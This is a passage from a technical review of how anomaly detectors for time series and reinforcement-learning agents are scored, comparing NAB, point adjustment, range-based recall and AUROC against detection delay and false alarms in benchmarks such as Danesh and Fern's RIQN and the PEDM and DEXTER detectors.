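| Step 50 | 0.85 | 93 |
| Step 75 | 0.55 | 78 |
| Step 90 | 0.24 | 63 |
| Step 99 | 0.02 | 52 |
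| None | −1 | 0 |

The first 50 steps of delay lower the score by 0.14 points, little more than the penalty for one false alarm, and the next 40 lower it by 0.60. Detecting the anomaly at all matters far more, because an alarm at step 50 scores 1.85 points more than a miss, a difference equal to the penalty for nearly 17 false alarms. A detector that always waits until the last step of the window still gets about half marks.

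An alarm one step later gets no credit because it falls outside the window, which then counts as missed. Lavin and Ahmad chose a smooth curve so that small labelling errors would not cause large changes in the score, but the miss penalty makes the score drop by a full point at the end of the window.

Different users can choose different weights. A missed fault can stop a factory, while a team watching hundreds of servers may prefer an occasional miss to constant false alarms. Lavin and Ahmad therefore offer a standard scoring profile, one that penalizes false alarms more, and one that penalizes misses more. Numenta's detector came first under all three in their original comparison. Under the standard profile it scored 64.7, against 47.1 for a detector from Twitter, 35.7 for one from Etsy, and 16.8 for a detector that gave random scores.

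### Criticism of the Numenta score

The random detector should have scored about zero. Lavin and Ahmad explain that it did better because NAB uses the full dataset to find the threshold that gives each detector its highest score. Every detector's threshold is therefore tuned on the test data. Numenta's FAQ for the benchmark (2015) adds that the search runs separately for each cost profile, and responds to concerns about overfitting by citing the variety of the data. That variety makes it harder to tune a detector's many parameters to the benchmark, but the threshold is still tuned on the test data. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) also lists NAB among the scores that random alarms can inflate.

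The placement of the windows matters more for agents. An alarm on the marked step earns 0.85, and one 50 steps earlier earns 0.99. Lavin and Ahmad intended earlier alarms to score higher, because they wanted detectors to warn of a problem before a person could see it. In one of their files, a subtle change in a machine's temperature came well before the machine failed catastrophically. In a recording like that, nobody knows exactly when the trouble began, so an early alarm may well be right.

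When researchers inject a fault, an alarm before the onset cannot be a response to it. Under NAB's rules, that alarm would score higher than one raised right at the onset, and a later alarm that did respond to the fault would not count. A detector that alarms at random on 1% of steps has a 39% chance of raising at least one alarm in the 50 steps before the onset.

Freeman, Merriman and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental Comparison and Survey of Twelve Time Series Anomaly Detection Algorithms*, show how much this can change a ranking. On ten series with seasonal patterns, a detector called Anomalous ranked 11th by AUROC and first by NAB score. It divides the series into stretches and flags only the first step of each unusual one. In the individual results they report, its AUROC is low, at about 0.50, as detector B's was in the forty-step example, because it rarely flags the marked step itself.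 But the step it flags often falls inside the window and before the mark, where NAB gives the most credit.

Freeman and colleagues conclude that the reward for early detection may outweigh many false alarms. By the arithmetic above, earliness within the window offsets at most about nine false alarms, and landing anywhere in the window offsets another nine. So the width of the window contributes to this problem at least as much as the slope of the curve. In another of their examples, Numenta's detector raised two alarms shortly before a marked anomaly. It received 99.96 out of 100 from NAB, but 0.5 out of 1 from a score that divides the series into fixed windows and combines precision and recall.

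Numenta answers the complaint that its scores don't track precision and recall by saying that those measures leave out time. This is true, but it justifies having a delay penalty more than it justifies NAB's particular one. In *Precision and Recall for Time Series*, Tatbul, Lee and colleagues (2018) accept the aim but object that NAB's preference for early alarms is fixed, so users can't adapt it to their needs.

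Wu and Keogh criticised the data instead. They found mislabelled anomalies in several public benchmarks, including NAB, and noted that many anomalies lie near the end of a file because machines often run until they fail. A rule that always flags the last point therefore has a good chance of being right. In a thread on Numenta's forum titled *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, one user replied that a simple rule would have to work on all 58 NAB files, and that guesses near the end would seldom hit NAB's windows.

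### Point adjustment

Most research on time-series anomalies in the following years used a scoring method called point adjustment, which ignores delay. Xu and colleagues introduced it in 2018. The scorer treats every step of an anomalous segment as flagged if the detector flags any of them, then computes precision and recall per step. The argument for this method, as *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) summarises it, is that one alarm is enough for a human operator to look at the segment and find the whole anomaly.

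The adjustment can change a score greatly. In an example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), it raises recall from 0.20 to 0.79 and precision from 0.75 to 0.92, so F1, their harmonic mean, rises from 0.32 to 0.85.

In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection*, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave every step of five public datasets a random anomaly score to test how a detector with no skill would do. With point adjustment, the F1 scores were 0.969, 0.965, 0.931, 0.961 and 0.804, which rival those of published detectors. Without it, they were only 0.080 to 0.227.

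The cause is the length of the segments, which ran from about 100 to 5,000 steps. A random alarm will probably hit a long segment at least once, just as it would a long tolerance window. For example, in 10,000 steps with two anomalous segments of 500 steps each, an alarm that is on at random for 0.8% of steps hits each segment with probability 98%. After adjustment, it gets credit for about 982 of the 1,000 anomalous steps. It also raises 72 false alarms on the 9,000 normal steps, so its precision is 982/1,054, or 0.93, and its F1 is 0.96. Before adjustment, the same alarm is correct on 8 of the 80 steps it flags, and its F1 is below 0.02.

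If the anomalous steps came in segments of 10, the best random alarm would have an F1 of about 0.52, and with segments of 100, about 0.86. Without adjustment, its best F1 is 0.18, which it gets by staying on permanently. Adjustment raises the score because one lucky step counts as 500 detected steps, while each false alarm counts as a single step.

### Repairs, and what they do to delay

One fix, used in *TimeSeriesBench* (2024), is to count each anomalous segment once, however long it is. A detector that finds one segment of eight steps and raises two false alarms has a precision of 8/10 under point adjustment, but 1/3 when each segment counts once. Kim and colleagues proposed a different fix, PA%K, which counts a whole segment as detected only if the detector flagged at least K% of it. This prevents a single lucky hit from earning credit for the whole segment, but it also penalises a detector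 that raises one correct alarm and stops.

Other repairs make the score depend on delay. *TimeSeriesBench* includes a version that requires an alarm within k steps of the segment's start. *Navigating the Metric Maze* describes this version and another that gives credit only from the first correct alarm onwards, so an alarm halfway through a segment earns half the credit. *Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay Function* (2023) reduces the credit as delay grows and compares F1 at a fast and a slow rate of decay. If the two scores are close, the detector finds its segments quickly. Removing a fixed share of the remaining credit at each step penalizes short delays much more than NAB's curve does. At 10% a step, 35% of the credit is left after 10 steps.

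Tatbul and colleagues generalise precision and recall from single steps to ranges. Their recall for one anomalous range R is

recall(R) = α × existence + (1 − α) × cardinality × overlap

Existence is 1 if the detector flags at least one step of R. Overlap is the share of R that it flags, weighted by position. Cardinality is 1 if a single alarm range covers the flagged part and can be lower if the alarm is split into several ranges. The user chooses α and the weights. Tatbul and colleagues suggest heavier weights at the front of R for cancer detection, where an early response is critical, and at the back for firing a missile, where the response is irreversible and certainty matters more.

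With front weights, step i of an L-step anomaly has weight L − i + 1. The table shows the credit for a 100-step anomaly when the alarm starts after a delay and then stays on. For this table, the NAB window opens at the anomaly's onset and α is 0.

| Score | No delay | 10 steps | 50 steps | 90 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point adjustment | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Point adjustment, alarm within 20 steps | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
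| NAB credit | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.24 |
| Range-based recall, equal weights | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Range-based recall, front weights | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

A delay of 50 steps reduces the NAB credit by 14% and the front-weighted recall by 75%. Knowing only that a score falls with delay is therefore not enough to tell which detector it will rank higher.

The range-based figures also depend on the alarm staying on. A detector that flags only the onset step gets 0.02 with front weights, and 1.00 if α is 1, but then delay doesn't affect the score. Range-based precision doesn't measure delay either. In an example from *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025), a detector gets a precision of 1 whether it flags only the first step of a four-step anomaly or only the last.

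### Scores without a threshold

Volume under the surface, or VUS, needs no threshold. It surrounds each anomaly with a buffer of steps counted as partly anomalous, computes the area under a curve for many buffer widths and averages the results. VUS-ROC uses the ROC curve, and VUS-PR uses the precision-recall curve. Like NAB's windows, the buffer gives some credit to alarms just before the onset.

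A wider buffer also raises the score of a random detector. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) therefore subtracts the random detector's expected score and divides the result by the largest possible improvement over that score. If a random detector's expected VUS-ROC is 0.60, a detector with a VUS-ROC of 0.80 gets an adjusted score of 0.5. The same adjustment would turn an ordinary AUROC of 0.80 into 0.6, because chance is 0.50.

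In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) tested whether detectors without skill can still do well on the newer scores. Lyu compared random detectors with the best of six real ones on 250 series with one anomaly each. Under affiliation-F1, which gives credit for closeness in time, a single random run reached 90% of the best real score on 11% of the series. That share was 4% to 5% under the scores based on AUROC and at most 2% under most of those based on precision and recall. So the newer scores fixed the problem that Kim and colleagues found, as long as researchers report a single run.

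They often report the best of several. With the best of 41 random runs, the share rose to 98% for affiliation-F1 and 60% for VUS-ROC, but only 8% for VUS-PR. When an anomaly is one short segment, a random detector's AUROC varies widely from run to run, so the best of many runs can be very high. Its area under the precision-recall curve stays close to the fraction of steps that are anomalous, which has a median of 0.34% in these series.

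Rankings of the six real detectors varied less between scores than this might suggest, with a mean Kendall correlation of 0.684 between two scores. If there are no ties, this means that two scores on average put about 84% of detector pairs in the same order, or between 12 and 13 of the 15. But the best detector often changed with the score. This happened on 84% of the series among the replacement scores, and on 63% even among the scores that Lyu recommends. Six detectors are few, and Lyu calls this figure only indicative. The changes still matter because many papers compare detectors mainly to find the best one.

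Disagreement between scores doesn't show which one is right. *CCE* (2025) tests scores on artificial detectors whose correct order is known in advance, and measures how far each score's ranking departs from that order. This requires deciding beforehand what makes one detector better than another, which for an agent depends on how harmful a late alarm is.

### Applying these scores to agent episodes

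An agent episode usually has one fault, which lasts from its onset until the end of the episode. In the moon lander benchmark, the fault covers 334 of the 500 steps. Point adjustment would be close to useless there, because an alarm that fires at random on 1% of steps would have an F1 of 0.98 on the perturbed episodes despite a mean delay of 99 steps.

Lyu's preference for precision-recall scores doesn't apply here either, because it depends on anomalies being rare. Two thirds of the steps in a perturbed landing are anomalous, so random scores would already give an area of about 0.67 under the precision-recall curve.

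NAB's curve is usable if the window opens at the onset, but someone then has to choose the window's length. A delay of 25 steps lowers the score by 0.006 points if the window runs to the end of the episode, but by 0.14 points if the window is 50 steps long.

Range-based recall becomes much simpler if the first alarm at or after the onset counts as staying on until the end, as it would if it stopped the machine. With equal weights and α at 0, recall is then 1 minus the delay divided by the length of the fault. A miss gets 0, the same as a delay of 334 steps. Averaged over episodes, this is just the censored mean delay on a scale from 0 to 1. Front weights roughly square each episode's value before averaging, which can be enough to reverse a ranking. Take again the detector that alarms after 10 steps in six episodes and misses four, and the one that alarms after 100 steps in all ten:

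| Score, averaged over ten episodes | Fast, with four misses | Slow, with no misses |
|---|---|---|
| Censored mean delay | 140 steps | 100 steps |
| Recall after point adjustment | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| NAB credit, window from onset to end | 0.19 | 0.94 |
| Range-based recall, equal weights | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Range-based recall, front weights | 0.56 | 0.49 |

The fast detector wins only under front weights, where a delay of 100 steps loses half the credit. As when scoring by delay alone, an alarm that is always on would get full or nearly full marks on all five.

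## Danesh and Fern's 2021 benchmark: AUROC, delay and false alarms side by side

Most of the time-series scores either ignore delay or combine it with other measures in a single number. Danesh and Fern reported AUROC, delay and false alarms separately in an early benchmark for reinforcement learning agents. Every detector in their main comparison has all three scores, so their results show how often the three rank detectors differently.

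Danesh and Fern's paper has two versions. The shorter covers ten environments and four types of sensor fault, while the longer covers seven environments and eight types of anomaly, some in the sensors and some in the environment's dynamics. Three of the seven are small control tasks: the moon lander, CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) and Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm). The other four, Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D, are simulated robots that walk, run or hop.

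For each environment, Danesh and Fern recorded 10,000 nominal (anomaly-free) trajectories for training the detectors. They tested on 1,000 trajectories for each type of anomaly, with the anomaly beginning at a random step. They computed AUROC within each trajectory and averaged the results. Mittag and colleagues point out that this measure also rewards a score that merely drifts upwards.

CUSUM raises the alarms from the anomaly scores, using one fixed threshold (0.01 in the shorter version) and one fixed drift (0.0018). The drift is an allowance that keeps the running total from building up when nothing has changed. With a fixed threshold, the false alarm rate varies by detector and environment, from 7% to 20% per step in the longer version. Danesh and Fern's published code, *recurrent implicit quantile networks* (2021), includes an option that derives the threshold from an acceptable false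 alarm rate, which would have made the delays easier to compare.

### Faults that leave the agent running

The four sensor faults are random noise, a sensor that drops to zero, a sensor whose readings are multiplied by a constant, and a sensor that drifts slowly away from the true value. Danesh and Fern avoided faults that make the agent fall or crash soon after the onset. Such failures are easy to detect and leave no time to test whether a detector can warn of a disaster before it happens. In the notes to the benchmark's code, *Anomalous RL Environments* (Danesh and Fern, 2021), they add that an immediate failure doesn't show how robust the agent is.

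Danesh and Fern changed at most 20% of the observed features and chose the noise levels by testing the policies. The agents performed worse but did not collapse. In the shorter version, the average reward fell from 500 to 431 on CartPole and from 3,297 to 2,164 on Ant.

This makes the test harder and gives each trajectory enough anomalous steps for a meaningful AUROC. It also means the benchmark can't show whether an alarm after five steps would come in time, because little goes wrong that soon.

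*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis and colleagues) argues that noise drawn afresh at every step is too easy a test, because a detector can spot it from single steps. By contrast, a smudge on a camera lens causes errors that persist. The objection applies to the benchmark's random noise but less to its other three faults, which persist.

### Predicting several steps ahead

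The detector that Danesh and Fern proposed is RIQN, a recurrent implicit quantile network. It is a neural network with memory that predicts a distribution for an observed feature from that feature's past values. To predict several steps ahead, it draws a sample for the next step, treats the sample as if it had been observed, and repeats. Five such models draw eight samples each. The anomaly score is the average distance between the 40 samples and the actual observation:

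score at step t = average of |observation at t − prediction for t made at t − D|

D is the horizon, the number of steps the model looks ahead.

A longer horizon helps detect slow sensor drift. A model that predicts one step ahead starts from a reading that already contains nearly all the drift, so only the drift added in that step counts as error. With a horizon of 20, the error includes 20 steps of drift. Danesh and Fern found that AUROC for drifting sensors was much lower than for other sensor faults at a horizon of 1 and improved considerably at 10 and 20.

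Longer prediction horizons made AUROC much worse when a sensor suddenly dropped to zero. The reading is wrong immediately, so a one-step prediction is enough to detect it. Danesh and Fern attribute the lower AUROC partly to longer horizons spreading the anomaly score over time. The horizon mattered less for anomalies in the dynamics, where the shortest did slightly better.

Danesh and Fern also argue that with a horizon of D, the delay is at least D steps, since a prediction made at the onset can't be checked until D steps later. By the formula above, the delay can be shorter. The detector makes a new prediction at every step, so at the onset it checks one made D steps earlier, and the reading from a sensor that has just gone dead would already differ from that prediction.

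Their mean delays still did not fall below the floor. In the shorter version, they were 2 to 4.5 steps at a horizon of 1 and 11 to 15.1 steps at a horizon of 10. The longer version also reports that delays typically grew by about D, which would fit an evaluation that used only predictions started after the onset.

A delay of this size barely lowers AUROC. Suppose a fault lasts 250 steps, the scores of its first ten steps look exactly like normal ones, and every later score is higher than every normal one. AUROC is then 0.98. In the shorter version, increasing the horizon from 1 to 10 raised AUROC in five of the ten environments but lengthened the delay in all ten. On CartPole, AUROC rose from 0.910 to 0.939, while the mean delay rose from 2.3 to 11 steps and the false alarm rate from 3.5% to 4%. Someone choosing between these two horizons for CartPole would pick 10 based on AUROC, but 1 based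 on delay or false alarm rate.

### Where the three scores disagree

The longer version compares four detectors at a horizon of 1: RIQN; a variant of RIQN with mean sampling, which averages the samples at each step before predicting the next; NPN, a recurrent network that does not predict a distribution; and a random forest that predicts from a fixed window of past observations. Each detector has 14 sets of scores, one for each combination of seven environments and two groups of anomalies.

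Delay ranks the four detectors identically in all 14 cases: RIQN is fastest, followed by mean sampling, NPN and the random forest. (This reads one delay, printed as 7.34 steps for RIQN on HalfCheetah, as 4.34, the value that the row's printed average requires.) RIQN also has the lowest false alarm rate every time, sometimes tied. AUROC gives no such consistent order. On dynamics anomalies, it prefers mean sampling to plain RIQN in four of the seven environments:

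| Dynamics anomalies | AUROC, RIQN | AUROC, mean sampling | Delay, RIQN | Delay, mean sampling | False alarms, RIQN | False alarms, mean sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 0.834 | 0.856 | 4.22 | 6.24 | 9% | 9% |
| CartPole | 0.839 | 0.846 | 3.56 | 7.04 | 16% | 16% |
| LunarLander | 0.819 | 0.835 | 6.69 | 7.55 | 8% | 9% |
| Ant | 0.783 | 0.816 | 2.58 | 5.18 | 7% | 12% |

On Ant, mean sampling has twice RIQN's delay and more false alarms, so a badly chosen threshold can't explain the result. Raising mean sampling's threshold until it matched RIQN's 7% false alarm rate would only make its alarms later. With CUSUM as the alarm rule and the same drift setting, RIQN is therefore the better detector at that rate, even though its AUROC is lower. One possible reason is that AUROC weighs all anomalous steps equally, while the delay depends on the first few. A detector whose scores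 rise sharply at the onset and then fall would have a short delay but a low AUROC.

The reason the two variants differ is less clear. As Danesh and Fern describe it, the averaging changes only predictions more than one step ahead, so the two should behave alike at a horizon of 1. The differences may come from separate training runs, in which case we can learn little from them about mean sampling. Either way, which detector ranks higher depends on the score used.

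Which of the random forest and NPN does better also depends on the metric. On dynamics anomalies, the random forest has the higher AUROC in five of the seven environments, but it takes longer to detect the anomalies in all seven and never has a lower false alarm rate.

The most striking disagreement between AUROC and the other two metrics is probably a misprint. On Walker2D's sensor anomalies, RIQN has the shortest delay (4.52 steps) and the lowest false alarm rate (12%) of the four detectors, but also the lowest AUROC (0.740), while the random forest has an AUROC of 0.996. In the other six environments, the random forest has the lowest AUROC on sensor anomalies and RIQN has at least 0.979, so the Walker2D AUROCs appear to be in reverse order.

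The paper's text also suggests that the Walker2D row is reversed. Danesh and Fern write that RIQN has the best average AUROC at every horizon, but in the table as printed, its simple average is 0.894, below mean sampling's 0.898. With the Walker2D row reversed, the averages are 0.912 for RIQN and 0.900 for mean sampling, which agrees with the text. The disagreements on dynamics anomalies do not depend on this row.

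### Perfect scores and frequent false alarms

Outside Walker2D, eight sensor results have a printed AUROC of 1.000. Taken at face value, this means that practically every anomalous step scored higher than every earlier step of the same trajectory. A threshold chosen separately for each trajectory would then have given an alarm on the onset step and practically no false alarms. The actual alarms in these cases came an average of 3.4 to 5.8 steps after onset and were on for 7% to 14% of nominal steps.

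Some of this gap may come from thresholds that suit one trajectory and not the next, which a within-trajectory AUROC doesn't measure. The rest would come from CUSUM and its settings. Danesh and Fern expect that tuning CUSUM further might help somewhat, but that fundamentally different approaches will probably be necessary. For sensor anomalies, though, their AUROC figures give more reason to look at the alarm rule first.

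The perfect figures warrant some caution, though. An average of 1.000 over the sensor faults would require near-perfect scores on drifting sensors too, but the same paper describes these as much harder at this horizon. On Acrobot, RIQN averages 1.000 on one group of anomalies and 0.834 on the other. The average would be 0.917 if the groups count equally, but another table lists 0.890 as the average over all types.

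False alarm rates were similar for sensor and dynamics anomalies, but AUROC was much lower for dynamics anomalies. Danesh and Fern took this to suggest that missed anomalous steps were lowering AUROC. That is plausible, but the similar false alarm rates add little support. Nominal steps before the onset don't depend on which anomaly comes later, so the rates should be about the same in any case. The difference in RIQN's rate on Ant, 11% with sensor anomalies and 7% with dynamics anomalies, is harder to explain.

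### A five-step delay when one step in ten raises an alarm

False alarms on 10% of steps can make a detector look faster than it is. Suppose a detector always needs 8 steps to respond to a fault and also raises random false alarms on 10% of steps. In 41% of episodes, one of those random alarms will fall on the first five steps of the fault, and the scorer will count it as a detection. The recorded mean delay is then

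0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁸ = 5.1 steps

A detector that raised alarms at random, regardless of the fault, would still have a mean delay of 9 steps. Many of the delays in the longer version are around 5 to 8 steps, so they should be compared with those from random alarms at the same rate.

Based on the rounded figures, the random forest was slower than a random alarm with the same false alarm rate in 11 of its 14 results, including all seven for dynamics anomalies, where its AUROC was 0.74 to 0.81. NPN was slower than random in 7 results and mean sampling in 3. RIQN was slower in only one, on CartPole's sensor anomalies. Its AUROC there was 0.979, but at a false alarm rate of 17% its delay was 5.06 steps, compared with 4.9 for a random alarm.

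If the false alarms came in runs, comparing the detector with a random alarm is somewhat unfair, as it was for the monkey. But a detector with an AUROC near 1 should still beat a random alarm easily.

RIQN looks much better in the shorter version, where its false alarm rates at a horizon of 1 were 2.4% to 7%. On Acrobot, its mean delay was 2.5 steps at a false alarm rate of 2.4%, while an alarm firing at random at that rate would take about 41 steps. On CartPole, its false alarm rate was 3.5%, compared with 16% or 17% in the longer version. Different anomalies can't explain the gap, for the reason already given, so the detector or the alarm settings had presumably changed.

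Danesh and Fern consider even the lower false alarm rates too high for many practical uses, and in the longer version they call for improvements by orders of magnitude. A clean CartPole episode lasts 500 steps, so a rate of 17% means 85 steps with a false alarm. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* later reported higher rates for RIQN, averaging 28% on simulated robots and 31% on Atari games.

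Danesh and Fern don't say how they scored trajectories with no alarm after the onset. Such misses were probably rare at these false alarm rates. A detector that raised alarms at random on 10% of steps would go 50 steps without one in only about one episode in 200. The omission would matter more for a detector with few false alarms, the kind they hoped others would build.

They also don't say how they scored alarms raised before the onset, which must have been common. An example command in their code starts the anomaly at step 20, and even in that short time, a detector that raises alarms at random on 10% of steps has an 88% chance of raising at least one. If they had discarded every trajectory with an early alarm, they might have had few left to average. They probably ignored early alarms and used the first one after the onset, which would let a detector shorten its recorded delay by raising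 more alarms.

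## DEXTER: per-step AUROC against time to detection

Danesh and Fern had reported detection delays, but Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) reported only AUROC for PEDM, the next influential detector for reinforcement learning agents. They introduced it in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. PEDM trains several neural networks on resampled clean data. Each network takes a state and an action and draws candidate next states. The anomaly score is the prediction error of the best candidate, so a transition scores high only if every candidate is far from the actual next state.

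Existing benchmarks were few and simple, so Haider and colleagues also designed new faults, such as a heavier body or disturbed agent actions. PEDM had the highest per-transition AUROC on almost all of these faults, and it tied with RIQN on Danesh and Fern's tests.

In 2024, Nasvytis and colleagues objected that AUROC gives no decision rule. An operator still has to choose a threshold, normally without having seen the fault. They also objected that earlier detectors judged each step separately instead of accumulating evidence, although Danesh and Fern had already run CUSUM on their scores. Nasvytis and colleagues added a way to set the CUSUM threshold from a chosen false alarm rate per episode.

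Haider, Roscher and colleagues, who developed PEDM, found a related problem in *Can you trust your Agent?* (2024). They trained a simulated robot arm to move a box and then changed the box. For each drop from more than 10 cm, they worked backwards to find the last step at which stopping the arm would have prevented it. With a box 20 times heavier, PEDM and another prediction-based detector had almost the same AUROC (0.78 and 0.77) and similar false positive rates (56% and 54%). But PEDM raised the alarm in time to prevent 43% of the drops, compared with only 13% for the other detector.

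### One false alarm in a hundred episodes

DEXTER computes hundreds of statistics, such as the number of peaks and the autocorrelation, from the last ten values of each state variable. Isolation forests, sets of random decision trees that separate unusual points in few splits, score each variable's statistics. The anomaly score is the average of these scores.

DEXTER+C runs CUSUM on these scores. If A is the score of the current step and Ā the mean score on clean episodes, the running total is

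S ← max(0, S + A − Ā)

and the alarm comes when S exceeds a threshold. Nasvytis and colleagues set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the highest totals from held-out clean episodes. They treat PEDM's scores in the same way and call the result PEDM+C. Both detectors should then raise a false alarm in 1% of clean episodes.

This target is strict. In 200-step episodes, a detector with a constant false alarm rate could raise only about one false alarm per 20,000 steps, whereas Danesh and Fern's detectors raised alarms on 7% to 20% of clean steps. If both detectors meet the same target, their delays are also comparable.

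Detection time is the mean number of steps until the alarm, counting each miss as the maximum episode length, which is 200 steps on CartPole and about 201 on Reacher, a jointed arm that reaches for a target. Nasvytis and colleagues list these times only for the CUSUM versions, so we can't tell from their results whether CUSUM made detection faster. When Mittag and colleagues retested DEXTER in 2026, it took 46.4 steps without CUSUM, at a per-step false alarm rate of 4.9%, and 131.8 steps with CUSUM, at a rate of 4.2%. Plain PEDM took 12.5 steps.

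### Four reversals in twenty tests

Nasvytis and colleagues ran both detectors on five of the faults from the PEDM paper, each in a minor and a severe form, on CartPole and Reacher. In 16 of these 20 tests, the detector with the higher AUROC was also faster to detect the fault. The other four are the first four rows of this table.

| Test | AUROC, PEDM | AUROC, DEXTER | Steps, PEDM+C | Steps, DEXTER+C |
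|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, minor action offset | 0.82 | 0.76 | 200.0 | 44.0 |
| Reacher, severe action factor | 0.95 | 0.69 | 196.6 | 53.3 |
| Reacher, severe action offset | 0.98 | 0.66 | 192.3 | 65.6 |
| Reacher, severe force vector | 0.98 | 0.69 | 200.8 | 55.2 |
| Reacher, severe action noise | 0.99 | 0.62 | 52.7 | 129.9 |
| CartPole, severe force vector | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.1 | 200.0 |

An action offset adds a constant to the agent's actions, an action factor multiplies them, and a force vector is an external push. On CartPole with a severe push, per-step AUROC and time to detection agree completely. PEDM separates the steps perfectly and raises the alarm almost immediately, while DEXTER does barely better than chance and never raises an alarm.

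In all four tests where AUROC and detection time favor different detectors, PEDM has the higher AUROC and DEXTER+C is faster. PEDM has the higher AUROC in ten of the 20 tests but is faster in only six. Nasvytis and colleagues conclude that DEXTER generally does better on minor faults and PEDM on severe ones, with or without CUSUM. This does not hold for detection time on Reacher, where DEXTER+C was faster on four of the five severe faults.

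They also ran 32 tests of their own, in which random noise is present from the start and becomes correlated from step to step at the onset. AUROC and detection time disagreed in five of these, always by less than ten steps of detection time. DEXTER was usually far ahead on both.

### How a high AUROC can come with almost no alarms

On Reacher with a severe push, PEDM+C had a mean detection time of 200.8 steps, and a miss counted as about 201 steps. It therefore missed almost every fault, even though PEDM's AUROC was 0.98.

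One possible cause is in the paper's appendix, where Nasvytis and colleagues explain that they report the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC. If the scores fell after the fault and the ordinary AUROC was 0.02, the table would still list 0.98. Their CUSUM adds up only upward deviations, so its total would stay near zero and it would never raise an alarm. PEDM's scores could fall this way if, for example, a strong push pinned the arm in place and made its next state very easy to predict. A second CUSUM for downward deviations would then catch the fault.

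The scores could also rise after the fault, but by too little for CUSUM to raise an alarm in time. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while CUSUM adds up their sizes. Suppose every clean step scores 1, except that 2% of the clean 200-step episodes contain a single spike of 500. After a fault, every step scores 2. AUROC is 0.9999, because only one clean step in 10,000 scores higher than the anomalous ones. But the spikes push the alarm threshold, the 99th percentile of the clean maxima, to nearly 500. The total grows by less than 1 per step after a fault, so the episode ends long before the total reaches the threshold.

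Differences between clean episodes can have the same effect. An episode that scores 0.1 above average throughout reaches a total of 20 after 200 steps, and a few such episodes are enough to raise the threshold. Computing AUROC within each episode, as Danesh and Fern did, would prevent these differences from lowering it. Nasvytis and colleagues don't say whether they computed it this way.

The CartPole reversal seems to be more a problem of size than of direction. PEDM+C never detected the minor action offset, where PEDM's AUROC was 0.82, but it detected minor action noise in 76.3 steps, where the AUROC was only 0.66. Noise probably causes a few large errors, which add up quickly. A small constant offset would cause slightly larger errors on most steps, which raises AUROC more, but their total may never reach the threshold.

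Either explanation could hold on Reacher. PEDM+C detected severe action noise there in 52.7 steps, so its threshold was reachable, assuming the same clean episodes were used to set it for every fault. The ordinary AUROC, without the switch to 1 − AUROC, would show whether PEDM's scores rose or fell on the other severe faults.

### About fifty steps, whatever the fault

DEXTER+C's detection times are also odd because they lie between 42 and 56 steps in 16 of the 20 tests, although the faults differ in kind and strength. A stronger fault should normally shorten the delay, but DEXTER+C took longer to detect the severe version in eight of the ten pairs. DEXTER's AUROC also varies little across the ten minor faults, staying between 0.71 and 0.76.

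Part of the explanation may be that each miss counts as 200 steps. In the tests with correlated noise, the onset is a random step at least five steps from either end of the episode. If that also holds here, a detector that always needed 29 steps would miss the 13% of faults that begin too late, and its recorded mean would be about 50 steps, half of it from misses.

The same rule may explain the 200.0 steps for the severe push on CartPole. A strong push can topple the pole within a few steps, ending the episode before DEXTER's ten-step window fills with readings from after the fault. DEXTER would then miss the fault, and the miss would still count as 200 steps.

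Neither point explains why a small change in body mass and a large change in the agent's actions should take about equally long to detect. A score that drifts upwards during every episode could explain this. It would give a similar AUROC whatever the fault, and CUSUM would add up the drift until it raised an alarm. However, Mittag and colleagues found no such drift in DEXTER's scores in their six environments, though these did not include CartPole or Reacher.

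False alarm counts would help settle the matter, but Nasvytis and colleagues report only the 1% target, not the false alarm rate the detectors had in testing. They also don't say how they treat alarms raised before the onset. If DEXTER+C met its target, a mean of 50 steps is very good. But an alarm that goes off at random on 2% to 3% of steps would also have a recorded mean of about 50, and it would raise a false alarm in at least 98% of clean 200-step episodes.

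### A threshold for a different sum

There is a specific reason to doubt that the detectors met the target. In the algorithm as printed, the sum used to set the threshold has no reset:

S ← S + A − Ā

During testing, the sum resets at zero. The sum is never lower with a reset than without one, so the mismatch can only push false alarms above the target.

The increase in false alarms is small if the scores on clean episodes are independent and vary around Ā. The sum without a reset then behaves like a random walk, while the sum with a reset behaves like the distance of such a walk from zero and crosses a high threshold about twice as often. This would raise the false alarm rate from 1% to about 2%.

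Drift makes the mismatch much worse. Suppose clean scores are 0.1 below average for the first 100 steps and 0.1 above it for the next 100. Without a reset, the sum falls to −10 and climbs back to 0, so its maximum is 0 and the threshold is very low. With a reset, the sum stays at 0 for the first half and then climbs to 10. A threshold of 2 would give a false alarm about 20 steps into the second half of every clean episode. If the code that produced the results follows the printed algorithm, even a slight drift could cause alarms at nearly the same step regardless of the fault.

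The false alarm rate also depends on the number of clean episodes. A threshold set at the highest score in n clean episodes has an expected false alarm rate of 1/(n + 1) per episode, so a 1% rate requires 99 clean episodes. With 20, the expected rate is nearly 5%.

Missed detections give indirect evidence about false alarms, because a detector that hardly ever raises an alarm after the onset can't be raising many on steps that look normal to it. In one Reacher test with correlated noise, DEXTER+C had a mean detection time of 199.0 steps, so its false alarms must have been rare. PEDM+C raised alarms just as rarely on most of the Reacher faults in the table above. On those faults, DEXTER+C's longest detection time was 129.9 steps, which is too short to show that its false alarms were rare. So in the three Reacher reversals, PEDM+C probably had very few false alarms, while DEXTER+C may have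 had few or many. If it had many, some of its lead in detection time came from a laxer threshold.

### Alarms at the start of the episode

Nasvytis and colleagues also included two changepoint detectors from statistics in the tests with correlated noise. On Reacher, these had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.53. Nasvytis and colleagues write that in the vast majority of cases, the detectors signaled a change at one of the earliest steps of the episode. These were false alarms, because the onset is never that early.

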